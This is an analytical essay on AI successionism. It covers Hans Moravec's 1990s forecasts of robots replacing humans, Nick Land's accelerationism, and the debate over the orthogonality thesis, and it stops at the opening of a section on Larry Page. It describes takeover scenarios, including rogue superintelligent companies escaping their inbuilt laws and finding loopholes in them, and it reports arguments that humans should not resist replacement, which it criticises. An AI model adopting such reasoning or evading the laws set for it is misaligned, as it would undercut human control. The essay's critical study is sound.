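# AI successionism since the 2010s and its roots in the 1990s

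## Successionism and Moravec's case for it in the 1990s

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or good, for artificial intelligence to replace humanity, either by taking control of the world from people or by existing in their place. Its adherents predict that machines will one day outdo people at everything, and many think people should welcome this. Since the 2010s, its defenders have included well-known figures in AI research and the AI industry, as well as members of effective accelerationism, an online movement that urges the fastest possible development of AI. Much of what they argue had already appeared in the 1990s in the books and articles of the roboticist Hans Moravec and in the writings of the philosopher Nick Land and his circle at the University of Warwick.

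The view is older than the term "successionism". Critch (2024) introduced the term in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* "for lack of a better term", so he evidently knew of no existing one. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who divides his time between a medical start-up and work on AI risk, opposes the view. In his narrow sense, a successionist expects machine species to cause human extinction within the lifetimes of people now alive, and accepts it. This acceptance need not rest on a theory. Critch lists several sources, including shortsightedness, tribal loyalty, hatred of humanity and "AI parentism", the habit of seeing AI systems as humanity's children. The word has since come to include people who would accept machines ruling over surviving humans.

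Successionist writing usually mixes three claims. The inevitability claim is that AI will take over from humans whatever anyone does. The desirability claim is that a future run or inhabited by AI instead of humans would be good, or better than a human one. The non-resistance claim is that people should not try to prevent or control the succession. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training software by reward), making this last claim: "we should not resist succession". Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, expects successionist ideologies to present replacement as "some combination of desirable, heroic, or inevitable". Such combinations make it easy to lose track of which claim the argument depends on.

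Even if succession is inevitable or desirable, it does not follow that people shouldn't resist it. Effort can affect when and how an inevitable event happens, as medicine does with death. To get from inevitability to non-resistance, one must also assume, for example, that resistance would not change the timing or form of succession, or that it would do more harm than good. Desirability is not enough either, because a good outcome can be brought about by impermissible means, and the people who stand to lose by it may have a right to refuse. Inevitability and desirability are also independent, since someone can expect machine rule and dread it. Critch puts the chance that humanity survives the development of AI at about 15%, and he asks his readers to change that figure if they can.

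Forms of succession also differ in what AI would take over. In control succession, AI replaces humans in making the decisions that shape the future, though humans may go on living, perhaps very comfortably. In experiential succession, AI replaces humans as the beings whose experiences give the world its value. A defender of control succession has to show that AI would decide well, which could in principle be true even if no machine ever felt anything. The case for experiential succession depends on machines being conscious, because if the machines that outlast humanity have no experiences, their future cannot go well for anyone.

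Both differ from merger, in which people rebuild themselves with implants or copy their minds into computers until little or nothing biological is left. People who merge survive, at least if a copied or gradually rebuilt mind is still the same person, while people who give way to a replacement do not. Moravec moved easily between merger and replacement, so a reader has to check which one he means.

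### Moravec's forecast

Moravec worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute in Pittsburgh, where he built robots that could find their way around a room. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he foresaw a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he presented this as good news. He restated the case in several articles, most fully in *The Age of Robots* (1993). In 1995 *Wired* published *Superhumanism*, a long interview in which the science-fiction writer Charles Platt pressed him on the weak points of his case.

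The forecast starts from the retina, the part of the human nervous system that researchers understood best. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, estimated that each of the retina's million output fibres delivers about ten results a second, and that a computer-vision program needs at least a hundred instructions to produce one such result. Matching the retina would therefore take a billion instructions a second. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise, which gave ten trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. This was about a million times the power of a desktop computer in 1989. The price of computation had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate it would take forty years to close the gap.

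The compromise factor looks arbitrary, but it matters less than one might think. At a thousandfold every twenty years, an error of a factor of ten in the brain estimate moves the date by less than seven years. The forecast is far more exposed on two other sides: the trend has to hold, and somebody has to write the software. On software Moravec had a hope more than an argument. He expected robotics to retrace the evolution of animal minds, adding one capability at a time, while conventional AI research perfected reasoning separately. In *The Age of Robots* he laid this out as four generations of "universal robots", with computing power in MIPS (millions of instructions per second):

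| Generation | Dates | Computing power | Comparable to | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | Reptile | General perception, handling of objects, mobility |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | Mammal | Learning on the job |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS | Primate | Simulating the world before acting in it |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 MIPS | Human | Reasoning |

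Moravec's figure for the computing power of the last generation of robots was uncertain. His 1993 forecast gave the "human-class" robot ten trillion instructions a second, or 10,000,000 MIPS, which was less than a third of the power he had calculated for a human brain. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, raised the figure tenfold but kept the same dates. In 1995 he gave Platt the closing year of each date range, ending with a world around 2040 in which people do no job better than robots.

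### The argument in six parts

A case for succession requires more than a forecast of clever machines. Moravec's case has six parts, though he never numbered them, and they do not all support the same claim.

(1) Competition and cheap computing make machine superiority inevitable. Robots displace labour in factories, then in offices, and finally in management and research, because competing businesses cannot afford to forgo the savings. Moravec saw no way back, since without modern technology "most of us would starve", and he compared people like himself to "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". Two of his other remarks to Platt are hard to reconcile with that comparison. He rated his projection as at least 50 percent probable, which is confident but well short of inevitable. And when Platt asked about people who do not want this sort of progress, he answered that the free market would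 force nothing on anyone, because each household could decide whether to buy the cleaning robot and each later upgrade. But a household that buys a cleaning robot has not agreed to be succeeded by machines, and millions of free purchases can add up to a result that none of the buyers chose. The market argument therefore supports the claim that succession will happen, but does little to show that anybody consented to it.

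(2) Intelligent machines are humanity's offspring, its "mind children", and they carry its culture. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) distinguished two kinds of human heredity, biological heredity in DNA and cultural heredity, which passes between minds through example, language, books and, lately, machines. Culture changes much faster than DNA, and once machines can maintain and improve themselves, it no longer needs human bodies. Brad Leithauser titled his *New Yorker* review of *Mind Children* *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), after a remark of Moravec's that sums up this attitude. Moravec saw a change of generations where others saw extinction, and he told Platt that the robots would no more mean the end of humanity than children mean the end of the adults before them.

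The comparison of robots to children is imperfect because parents die whether or not they have children, whereas the robots would end a lineage that might otherwise have continued. It also requires the machines to inherit human values, not just human knowledge. Moravec (1999) still wrote in *Robot* that they would "share our goals and values". The reason given in the *Wired* interview is that the machines will develop from human programming much as a child develops from its parents' DNA. But unlike a child, who cannot rewrite its DNA, Moravec's machines continually redesign themselves.

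(3) Succession continues evolution. Natural selection took some three billion years to produce nervous systems that can learn. Learning then became a faster form of evolution, because it doesn't need a new body for every experiment. Language and foresight sped the process up again, and on Moravec's account thinking machines are the next step. "It really is evolution", he told Platt. This idea makes succession look both unstoppable, because people don't decide whether evolution happens, and respectable, because evolution also produced human beings.

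Selection does not make its results respectable, because it favours whatever persists and spreads, whether or not that is worth having. Moravec was also inconsistent about how far his machines would escape selection. In 1989 he wrote that culture would "break free of its limiting Darwinian roots", but in 1993 he wrote that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter" among the machines in space. If the later statement is right, competition will decide which minds fill the universe, and a mind's merits will matter only if they help it compete.

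(4) The human form is limited. People live just long enough to begin working things out before their brains deteriorate. The brain also dates from the Stone Age and is poorly suited to cities of strangers and unnatural jobs. Protein is stable only within a narrow range of temperature and pressure, and neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second. Sooner or later humanity would face something it could not handle, such as an ice age, an unstable sun or a large comet. Moravec also appealed to boredom, asking Platt whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera".

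These are all reasons for improving human beings, or for getting some of them off the Earth. They are reasons for replacing humans only if improvement cannot go far enough. Moravec argued that genetic engineering could not, since an engineered human would presumably still consist of protein and neurons. But he did not think mind transfer was limited in this way, and he considered it feasible. The limits of the body are therefore, by themselves, at least as good a reason for merger as for succession.

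(5) Much of humanity will be remembered or preserved. The machines will be curious about their ancestors, as biologists are about the origins of life. With enough computing power, they could also easily simulate the whole of human civilisation, using data compression to drop whatever is redundant. The artist Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* includes an excerpt from a book Moravec was then writing, in which a sphere of computation spreads outward, "memorizing the old universe as it consumes it". The old universe's inhabitants live on inside the sphere and may not notice any change.

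This counts as survival only under the theory of personal identity that Moravec held, in which a person is a pattern and any faithful running of the pattern is that person. If the theory is wrong, the simulation is only a very detailed record of the past. Accepting the theory still leaves open who owns the simulator and what happens to the simulated people if the owner loses interest.

(6) Before any of this, in Moravec's scenario, humans enjoy a long retirement funded by taxes on robot companies. He saw that under full automation robots would produce goods but not buy them, and people would lose their wages. In the extreme case, warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford. His remedy was to tax the companies and distribute the money through Social Security, the American state pension, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. "I really see no alternative but retirement",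 he told Blair. He pointed to Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates as early examples, where oil wealth and foreign labour already supported most citizens.

Humans would stay in charge through elections, since robots would have no vote. Moravec had few qualms about keeping "even very superior thinking machines in disenfranchised bondage", provided that their builders made them enjoy it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are humanity's children. It is also doubtful how much control the vote would give humans. He expected companies competing for customers to build ever more accurate models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those same people would vote on the companies' taxes. Control succession could therefore be complete in everything but law while people still received their pensions. According to The Futurist (1999),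 Moravec was by then musing that retired humans might come to resemble animals in a nature preserve, or pets.

### A worthy successor, or humanity transformed

Moravec left open whether this future would be a replacement or a merger. In the abstract of *The Age of Robots* (1993), he wrote that, depending on one's point of view, humanity will have "produced a worthy successor" or will have overcome its inherited limits and become something new. He had already used the phrase "worthy successor", under which Daniel Faggella campaigns today, in the abstract of *The Universal Robot* in July 1991, and he used it again in 1994. None of these articles explains how a worthy successor would differ from an unworthy one, or who would assess the difference.

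Moravec himself leaned towards merging with machines. In *After Life* he called it disappointing to be "grandly upstaged" by artificial progeny, and wrote that he and others wanted to take a full part themselves. The route he described most vividly in *Mind Children* was an operation on a conscious patient. A robot surgeon simulates one thin layer of the brain and lets the patient switch between the tissue and the simulation to compare them. It then removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a machine.

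Yet under Moravec's 1993 political scheme, people who take this route have to leave Earth. He thought that humans with unlimited powers could trample the planet, deliberately or by accident. He therefore proposed that anyone who wants to exceed fixed biological bounds should give up legal standing as a human, along with the vote, the subsidised income and the right to live on Earth. In exchange they would get a severance payment and complete freedom in space. He called these emigrants "Exes", a name he also gave to robot companies that have lost their owners. Both kinds would trade designs and rebuild themselves until their different origins blurred. The result would then look the same whether humans had merged with machines or been replaced by them, although the difference matters a great deal to a person deciding whether to emigrate.

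### The instability Moravec conceded

The retirement lasts only as long as the companies obey. Moravec's plan to keep them obedient was an early proposal for what researchers now call alignment, making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend. In each automated company, powerful reasoning modules would do the planning, while much simpler modules would determine which outcomes are desirable. Lawmakers would write a counterpart of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics into the simpler modules, perhaps the entire body of corporate law, with human rights and anti-trust provisions. Such companies would not want to cheat and would be "happy to die to ensure their legality".

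Moravec did not expect the companies' laws to work the first time. The companies might find creative readings of them, so the laws would need a period of tuning. Accidents, unforeseen interactions or human malice might still produce a rogue company with superhuman intelligence and bad aims. To guard against this, he proposed "police" clauses, which would oblige law-abiding companies to cut off or fight an outlaw, and anti-trust clauses, which would make overgrown companies split up. The weak point is the tuning, because it requires humans to notice a misreading and correct it before it does lasting harm, and the companies are by hypothesis much cleverer than the humans.

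Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to repair the failures of the first, and that the whole system still looked unstable. "It is unstable", Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people built the machines and wrote their laws, and called that work the most important thing humanity would ever do.

In Moravec's story, the arrangement breaks down in space, partly because of the tax that pays for humanity's retirement. High taxes on large and dangerous facilities push companies to move their research into space, where energy and raw materials are cheap. When a parent company fails, its research division carries on alone among the asteroids. So far from humans, it rarely meets a situation to which its inbuilt laws apply, and the laws stop constraining it as it alters itself with no voters to direct it. "The result is self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", Moravec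 told Platt. Competition among such entities turns the available matter into machinery and the available sunlight into computation, and the swarm expands towards the Earth. Moravec thought humanity would not last long under those conditions, but that "the takeover will be swift and painless", because people would never know what had happened to them.

Moravec had one real argument that the machine minds would behave decently. He argued that minds that live for a very long time and remember everybody would shun cheats, so they would benefit from being trustworthy. That is plausible among parties who can help or harm one another, but retired humans would have little to offer such minds apart from their history.

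He thus made the inevitability and desirability claims openly, but made the non-resistance claim only for the distant future. For the decades of retirement he wanted taxes, inbuilt laws, policing and a ban on unlimited enhancement on Earth, which together amount to considerable resistance. He is a successionist because he expected these controls to fail eventually and was content for that to happen.

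According to Platt, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The mathematician Roger Penrose, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books in 1990, found the brain operation "horrific" and was alarmed by Moravec's calm about the loss of human control. He warned that if computers could simulate everything the brain does without being conscious, "insentient robots" would end up ruling the planet.

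## Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit

While Moravec was proposing pensions for a retired human race, the philosopher Nick Land was describing a machine takeover in which humanity would get nothing. Land taught at the University of Warwick in England and drew on French philosophy, cybernetics and films such as *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. He was as firm as Moravec in claiming that machines would inevitably take over, but he based the claim on how markets behave and hardly at all on the falling price of computing. Land's machines are more like invaders living off the society they occupy than the heirs Moravec imagined, who would remember humans as their ancestors.

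### The unit at Warwick

Land had a following before the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) existed. The New Yorker's profile of him, *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), opens at Virtual Futures, a conference on the Warwick campus in the spring of 1994, where academics, artists and hackers gathered to hear his talk "Meltdown". At a conference in 1996 he lay on the floor and recited cut-up poetry. Times Higher Education's *Cyber seers*, a report on Virtual Futures from the time, called his faction in the philosophy department "cybernetic materialists" and quoted an estimate that it included 70 per cent of the graduate school.

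The CCRU grew out of this scene in October 1995. It began as a base for the work of Sadie Plant, a theorist of technology and feminism, according to *Invaders from the Future*, a course outline from the Melbourne School of Continental Philosophy. Monoskop's *Cybernetic Culture Research Unit* lists other members, including the writer Kodwo Eshun; Mark Fisher, who later became a well-known critic of capitalism; and Steve Goodman, who makes music as Kode9.

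The arrangement with Warwick lasted about two years. According to Urbanomic, Land's publisher, Plant left academia in 1997 to write, Land became the group's central figure, and the university ejected the unit that same year. *Renegade Academia* (Reynolds, 2009) records the group's own account, which is that its frenzied interdisciplinary work had embarrassed the department. In an e-mail, the CCRU added that, officially, the unit "does not, has not, and will never exist". By its third year it was working from an office on the main street of Leamington Spa, a few miles away, according to a report quoted in *The Sociology of Intellectual Faddishness and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit* (Carrigan, 2014). Land resigned from Warwick in 1998. Ccru's *Resume* lists events the group organised after that, including a month-long show in London in 1999 and an appearance in Toronto in October 2001.

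The CCRU's members wrote "theory-fiction", which mixes philosophical argument, invented scholars, numerology and horror stories without marking where one ends and another begins. They wrote about their own history in the same way. The group announced on its website that it had sold the key concepts of its *Digital Hyperstition* volume to a games company, which would make its past the prehistory of a game. Much of what people now repeat about the CCRU comes from the group's own accounts, which were not meant to be reliable.

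The group's best-known coinage is "hyperstition". Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* reports that Land defines it as "fictions that make themselves real". The CCRU's fuller definition, which *Hyperstition Myth Science Cyclops* reproduces, also calls a hyperstition a fictional quantity that works as a time-travelling device. Part of this is ordinary social science and requires no time travel. If enough investors and engineers believe that machine intelligence is coming, their money and labour make it more likely to come, so a story about AI succession can help to cause it. This also weakens the inevitability claim, because people can change the beliefs that such a future depends on.

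### What Land took from Deleuze and Guattari

Land's vocabulary comes from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. They treated desire as a kind of production, whereas psychoanalysts had treated it as a lack, a person's wish for something missing. In their account, things connect and something flows between them, as milk flows from breast to mouth or labour from a worker into a loom. They called these connections "desiring-machines" and argued that they don't require a self that does the wanting. The theory was useful to Land because, if desire needs no person, a factory or a stock exchange can have it too.

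Deleuze and Guattari used "deterritorialisation" to mean the loosening of people, goods and practices from whatever had fixed their place, as when a peasant leaves the village and sells his labour to any employer. "Reterritorialisation" is the fixing of them again, in a nation, a family or a company. Deleuze and Guattari thought that capitalism always does both, dissolving old orders and then propping itself up with new or revived ones. They called the limit at which everything flows and nothing holds it "schizophrenia", meaning a tendency of the whole system more than an illness, and they called their method "schizoanalysis".

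One passage in the book became the founding text of accelerationism. In it, Deleuze and Guattari asked which path was revolutionary and suggested that it might be "to go still further" "in the movement of the market" and to "accelerate the process", as quoted in Compact. They were writing after the failed French uprising of May 1968 and hoped that the process would carry people beyond capitalism. In *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980) they advised caution, because someone who destroys every fixed arrangement at once may die. Land adopted the idea of acceleration but dismissed their later caution as a loss of nerve.

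### The argument of the 1990s essays

Land's case can be pieced together from three essays, though he never set it out step by step. "Circuitries" (1992) contains the theory of feedback. In negative feedback a system corrects its own deviations, as a thermostat does. In positive feedback the output strengthens the input, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound rises to a howl. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, regarded positive feedback mainly as a danger because it eventually wrecks the system. Land answered that this is true only of short runaway processes. A long one changes its own structure as it grows and so finds new ways to continue, and he thought modern industrial capitalism was a process of this kind. Plant and Land used the same idea in a joint essay, "Cyberpositive". According to the abstract of its Greek edition, the essay starts from Wiener's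 positive feedback and shows how market forces produce crises that destabilise government control.

The distinction between long and short runaways is a good one. A forest fire burns only what is already there, while an economy that spends its profits on better machines keeps expanding the range of resources it can use. But Land gave no test for telling a long runaway from a short one that has not ended yet, and three centuries of economic growth are consistent with both.

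"Machinic Desire" (1993) also claims that capital already behaves like an intelligence. Firms try methods, competition removes the worse ones, and the survivors invest their profits in further trials. The market as a whole thus searches and learns without anyone planning the result. Automation then moves more and more of this activity from people to machines. Land concluded that the history of capitalism is really "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space", which has to "assemble itself entirely from its enemy's resources", the enemy being humanity. He called the outcome "post-carbon replicator usurpation", meaning that self-copying systems not based on carbon chemistry displace living things.

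On a modest reading, the invasion describes how any process that converges on a result looks, in hindsight, as if the result had arranged the steps, and how expectations about AI influence investment today. Land usually meant more than this. He took from Kant the idea that time is a form the human mind gives to experience, and inferred that what lies outside experience need not follow the order of before and after. When Compact asked him in 2025 about fears that he had planted strange ideas in Silicon Valley, he said the picture was "completely the other way" and "That stuff is coming back to us." Nothing supports the literal reading, and the economic argument doesn't depend on it.

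"Meltdown" (1994) describes what happens to people as markets get better at producing intelligence. Governments try to regain control. Land uses the term "human security system" for everything that holds the process to human purposes, from police forces to morality and the sense of self. Its defenders have to use ever more advanced technology to keep control, which feeds the process they want to contain. Land states the outcome in the essay's best-known sentence, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", which d'Ancona quotes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*.

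Some of this has proved accurate. In 1994 many researchers still hoped to build AI from explicit rules, but "Meltdown" favoured "connectionist or antiformalist AI", meaning neural networks that learn from examples. Today's leading AI systems all descend from that approach. Land's short-term forecasts were less accurate. In 1995 he told *The Guardian* that signs pointed to "a really big upheaval" in 1996, when computing, broadcasting and telecommunications would converge.

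Land's argument does not fully explain how capital would go from using humans to discarding them. Capital has so far depended on people as workers, customers and owners. Better machines could remove the need for workers, but Land did not explain how machines would come to own firms and buy from one another. Moravec did see a problem here, so he wanted to tax the robot companies and give the proceeds to consumers.

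Land also did not argue that the outcome would be good for anyone. In their *Editors' Introduction* to *Fanged Noumena*, the 2011 collection of his essays, Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier describe him as using philosophy to "accelerate the obsolescence of humankind". Mackay, a former student, has recalled a talk in which Land proposed looking at the Black Death from the viewpoint of the rats. An older professor asked how this fitted into human experience. Land replied that human experience deserved about as much study as that of sea slugs, and that he didn't see "why it should receive any special priority". Someone who holds this view cannot count the end of humanity as a special loss, but the view gives no reason to count the machines' arrival as a gain either. Land's excitement about that arrival in the 1990s came instead from the idea of liberation, in which the process itself would be set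 free.

### What Plant and Fisher wanted instead

Other members of the CCRU started from much the same ideas and reached different conclusions, which suggests that the ideas alone do not lead to Land's. Plant's *Zeros + Ones* (1997) is a history of women and computing. It begins with Ada Lovelace, who in the 1840s wrote about programming Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine, and traces the computer back through the punched cards of the Jacquard loom to weaving, which was largely women's work. Plant noticed that women had often served as the working parts of other people's systems, as typists, telephonists and human "computers". She argued that men had treated both women and machines as instruments, and that men lose control of both when the instruments begin to act for themselves and connect with each other.

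For Plant, the "man" who loses control to the machines is a particular kind of man, and the people he controlled gain from his loss. Land wrote as if all human beings would share the same fate. Because some humans benefit in Plant's version, it can support a claim that the change is desirable. But it offers no reason to think that machines that escape men's control will stop at a point that suits women.

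Fisher's disagreement came later and was more fundamental. He never stopped admiring Land's writing, and in "Terminator vs. Avatar" (2010) he wrote that "Land was our Nietzsche", in a passage that opens *Okkultes Denken*, the German selection of Land's work. But the same essay argued that Land had taken up only half of Deleuze and Guattari's account of capitalism. Capitalism dissolves old forms of life, but it also has to rebuild families, nations and brands to keep people working and buying, and Fisher concluded that capital could never discard its human face. He added that near-monopolies run existing capitalism and suppress competition, which makes it a poor candidate for an accelerating, market-wide intelligence. In *Capitalist Realism* (2009) he had described a stagnant culture in which people could not imagine any alternative to the present system. Fisher's objection addresses the gap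 in Land's account, but it is less secure than when he wrote, because he could assume that capital would go on needing human workers, and advanced AI puts that in question.

In his last lectures before his death in 2017, Fisher turned to the philosopher Herbert Marcuse and the question of what people might want after capitalism. Lyddon's *Notes Towards an Accelerationist Theology* contrasts the emphasis on eros in this late work with Land's emphasis on the death drive.

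Left accelerationism took shape between these positions. Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek published its manifesto in 2013, three years after the critic Benjamin Noys gave "accelerationism" its current meaning, using it as a term of reproach. They agreed with Land that going back to a slower and more local life is hopeless. But they held that capitalism now obstructs technology by steering it towards trivial consumer goods. They also thought Land had confused speed with acceleration, since a society can move very fast inside limits that never change. They wanted a planned economy that would use automation to free people from work. Left accelerationists are not successionists, because they want people to stay in charge of technology as it accelerates.

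The central disagreement is over whether anyone can separate technological progress from the market competition that now drives it. If planners can, the runaway process Land described is only one of several ways technology could develop. Land maintained that they cannot, and that a plan strong enough to direct the process would only slow it down.

### Capital with a purpose of its own

After leaving Warwick, Land moved to Shanghai, and in the 2010s he reappeared as a leading writer of neoreaction, a movement of right-wing bloggers who reject democracy and would run states like companies. He now called the obstacle to acceleration "the Cathedral", a term from the blogger Mencius Moldbug (Curtis Yarvin) for the alliance of universities and media that supposedly governs Western opinion. Compact sees continuity in this, since Land had always wanted to free capitalism from whatever restrained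 it. In Verso's *On Nick Land*, the theorist McKenzie Wark resists reading the early work as if the later politics had been "always present in embryo". Both views can be right. The theory of runaway feedback doesn't entail neoreaction, but a writer who wants acceleration and thinks democratic control slows it has little reason to defend democracy.

"Teleoplexy" (2014) is the most sober restatement of the 1990s argument. The word combines "teleology", explanation by purposes, with "complexity". Land argued that money and machines, normally thought of as means to human ends, have become ends in themselves in modern economies, since firms make tools to earn profits and spend the profits on more tools. Prices allow this process to measure itself. A share price puts a present value on a company's future earnings, so expectations about the future guide investment today. This restates the idea of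 an invasion from the future in terms an economist could accept. Land conceded that accelerationism has a real subject only if capital is in fact self-directing. He proposed the idea as a research programme and did not claim to have shown it.

In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, a 2017 essay for the online magazine Jacobite, Land argued that the time available for decisions is shrinking, because events are speeding up while a more complicated world takes longer to think through. "Doing anything, at this point, would take too long", he wrote, and the underlying problem "appears to be a brake failure". He also rejected the left's hope of ending capitalism by accelerating it. In a line quoted by Blaze Media, he wrote that there is "no distinction to be made" between destroying capitalism and intensifying it.

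This is the closest Land comes to the non-resistance claim, though he argues that no one is left in a position to resist, not that resistance is wrong. The argument has some force as an observation about slow institutions, but it fails as a proof because some safeguards don't require deliberation in the moment. Stock exchanges, for example, automatically halt trading when prices fall past a limit set long before the crash. A society that expects to be too slow later can likewise set up its responses in advance.

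### The will to think

In a series of posts on his blog Xenosystems, which Passage Press has since collected as a book, Land attacked the orthogonality thesis. The thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If it is true, a superintelligence might care about nothing except making paperclips, in which case succession would be a disaster even by the standards of people who value minds more than species. The posts are the closest Land came to arguing that succession would be good.

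In "Against Orthogonality", Land starts from a premise his opponents accept, that an advanced AI will want to survive, gather resources and use them efficiently whatever else it wants, since these help with nearly every goal. Researchers call such aims "Omohundro drives", after the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Land claims that these are the only real purposes. In a passage Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he writes, "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." On this view, people come to love for its own sake something that once helped their ancestors reproduce.

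Pollack, a blogger, finds this plausible but rejects the conclusion. If nature is all there is and has no purposes, he is free to adopt whatever goals he likes, including the happiness of human societies. Land's observation may even count against Land's own view. When evolution turned a means into an end, the new end often stopped serving the original one, as when people use contraception to have sex without reproducing. The orthogonality thesis would lead one to expect a process that gives creatures goals their maker never had. *Book Review* (Taylor 2024), a long assessment of Xenosystems by a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky cites the same failure of evolution as a reason to think alignment is hard.

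Taylor considers "Will-to-Think" his best essay on the subject. It reworks a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. Gandhi refuses, since he opposes killing now, and the usual moral is that any intelligent agent will protect its present goals. Land replaces the pill with one that will make Gandhi vastly more intelligent and may change his values in ways he cannot foresee, because only someone who has taken it can think the changes through. In outline, the argument then runs:

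1. A large gain in intelligence may change a mind's values, and the mind cannot judge the change beforehand.
2. A mind offered such a gain must therefore either accept it or put its present values first.
3. To put present values first is to trust something above intelligence as a guide to doing right.
4. No one can defend that choice by reasoning, because to reason about it is already to treat thought as the judge.
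5. Minds that refuse to think further will lose to minds that do not refuse.
6. So anyone who wants anything consistently should want the greatest possible intelligence, which Land calls Pythia, after the oracle at Delphi.

He puts the conclusion in six words: "what we really want, is Pythia".

The essay's opening premise is sound, and it is the valuable part of the essay. People do revise their values when they think harder, and Taylor argues that unexamined values hardly apply to a universe they were not made for.

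The first problem is that the argument gives Gandhi only two choices, to take the pill or refuse it. A reader who replied to Taylor's review pointed out that he has many other options. He could look for a way to become smarter that carries less risk to his values, or first try to work out what it means to preserve or subvert a value. These options all involve more thinking, so wanting to pursue them before taking an unknown drug hardly makes Gandhi an opponent of thought.

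This also rebuts the charge of self-contradiction. A person can rely on reason to make a decision without being committed to wanting as much intelligence as possible, whatever it does to them. Land conflates trusting reasoning as a way of reaching conclusions with trusting the future wishes of whatever reasons best. Gandhi can trust reasoning completely and still doubt that a brilliant stranger with his memories will want what is right. To rule out that doubt, Land would have to show that intelligence improves values as well as changing them, which is the point in dispute.

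The appeal to competition has a different flaw. Even if minds that improve themselves beat minds that don't, a paperclip maximiser would improve itself too, because a cleverer machine makes more paperclips. Competition therefore favours intelligence without selecting against odd final goals, and the winner may still be the machine Bostrom feared. Winning also wouldn't show that its goals were good. Land partly answers this in a post called "Hell-Baked", where he claims that "everything of value has been built in Hell", by which he means natural selection. This is a grimmer version of Moravec's appeal to evolution, and it is no better as a reason to let selection determine what comes next.

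A reader can accept the first five premises without accepting the last, because an argument for improving one's own mind is not an argument for handing the world to another mind. Gandhi takes the pill himself, and whatever he becomes develops from his own thinking, so there is at least a case for calling the result his considered judgement. When people build Pythia, the machine does the thinking, and they may not be there when it finishes.

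Taylor thinks the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom stated it is too strong, but that Land's denial of it goes too far in the other direction. She sides with Land about human beings and says she would be inclined to take the pill. But she thinks a machine with a fixed, arbitrary goal is at least theoretically possible, although she doubts that anyone could easily build one. She argues that preferences and intelligence are not strictly independent, because preferences become more consistent as intelligence rises. An agent with circular preferences, who likes apples better than pears, pears better than plums and plums better than apples, will pay for a series of swaps that leaves it with the fruit it started with and less money. Avoiding every such trap takes a great deal of computation. Yet even an agent with perfectly consistent preferences could, on her account, prefer anything.

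That concession does little to support successionists. Greater consistency makes a mind harder to exploit, but a consistent mind can pursue paperclips as readily as anything else. Taylor expects a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser to behave much alike for perhaps millions of years, since both would first convert most of the Earth into computing material and send probes across the galaxy. Taylor expects them to differ only in how they use the resources they gain, but that use is most of what matters to anyone who cares what the future contains.

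### Land's readers since 2024

For most of his career, Land had few readers outside philosophy and a small online audience. He drew wider attention in 2024 and 2025, as the Xenosystems book appeared and AI companies began to talk openly about building superintelligence. The art magazine Spike (2025) surveyed the sudden coverage, including that in the *Financial Times* and *Tablet*. Spike objected that *Tablet*, which had called Land "the most important name in Silicon Valley you’ve never heard of", did not mention what Spike called his "rampant antisemitism". In the same year, a guest on Tucker Carlson's show described Land as in touch with demons and his ideas as "huge in Silicon Valley".

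There is less evidence for that influence than the press coverage suggests. Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, an interview for *The Spectator*, reports that people in Silicon Valley see him as "almost a mythic figure" and that the investor Marc Andreessen lists him as a "patron saint". Taylor had met "a few Landians" over a couple of years. *The New Yorker* published a long profile of his San Francisco following. These accounts show that he has admirers, at least one of them powerful, but nobody has counted his readers in the AI industry or traced a company's decision to his books. Land told *Compact* that he had "no idea" how far his influence went and was not in regular contact with anyone there.

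Land's admirers may also have misread him. Vincent Lê, who has written a book on Land's philosophy, distinguishes him in *The no-human future* (Aeon, June 2026) from the terrorists and technology entrepreneurs who treat accelerationism as a weapon for remaking the world. In Land's account, capital uses the entrepreneurs, so they cannot wield accelerationism as a weapon. The philosopher Reza Negarestani, whose early work belongs to the same tradition, objected to Land's account in an essay for Triple Ampersand (2025). He accused Land of "the promotion of destiny into warrant", meaning that Land treated the claim that something will happen as permission for it. Negarestani granted that a culture can reach a point where no amount of thought will master a trend, but he denied that this excuses anyone from giving reasons in the name of realism.

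## Larry Page, Elon Musk and the word "speciesist"

By 2015, Larry Page had reportedly argued for AI succession at a party and called his friend Elon Musk a "speciesist", meaning someone biased in favour of his own species. Page co-founded Google and was running it in 2014, when it bought the AI laboratory DeepMind. Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, has told the story many times, most recently under oath. Page has apparently never told his side in public, so what people know of his views comes from others, and much of it from Musk, who now competes with Google in AI.

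### The accounts and their sources

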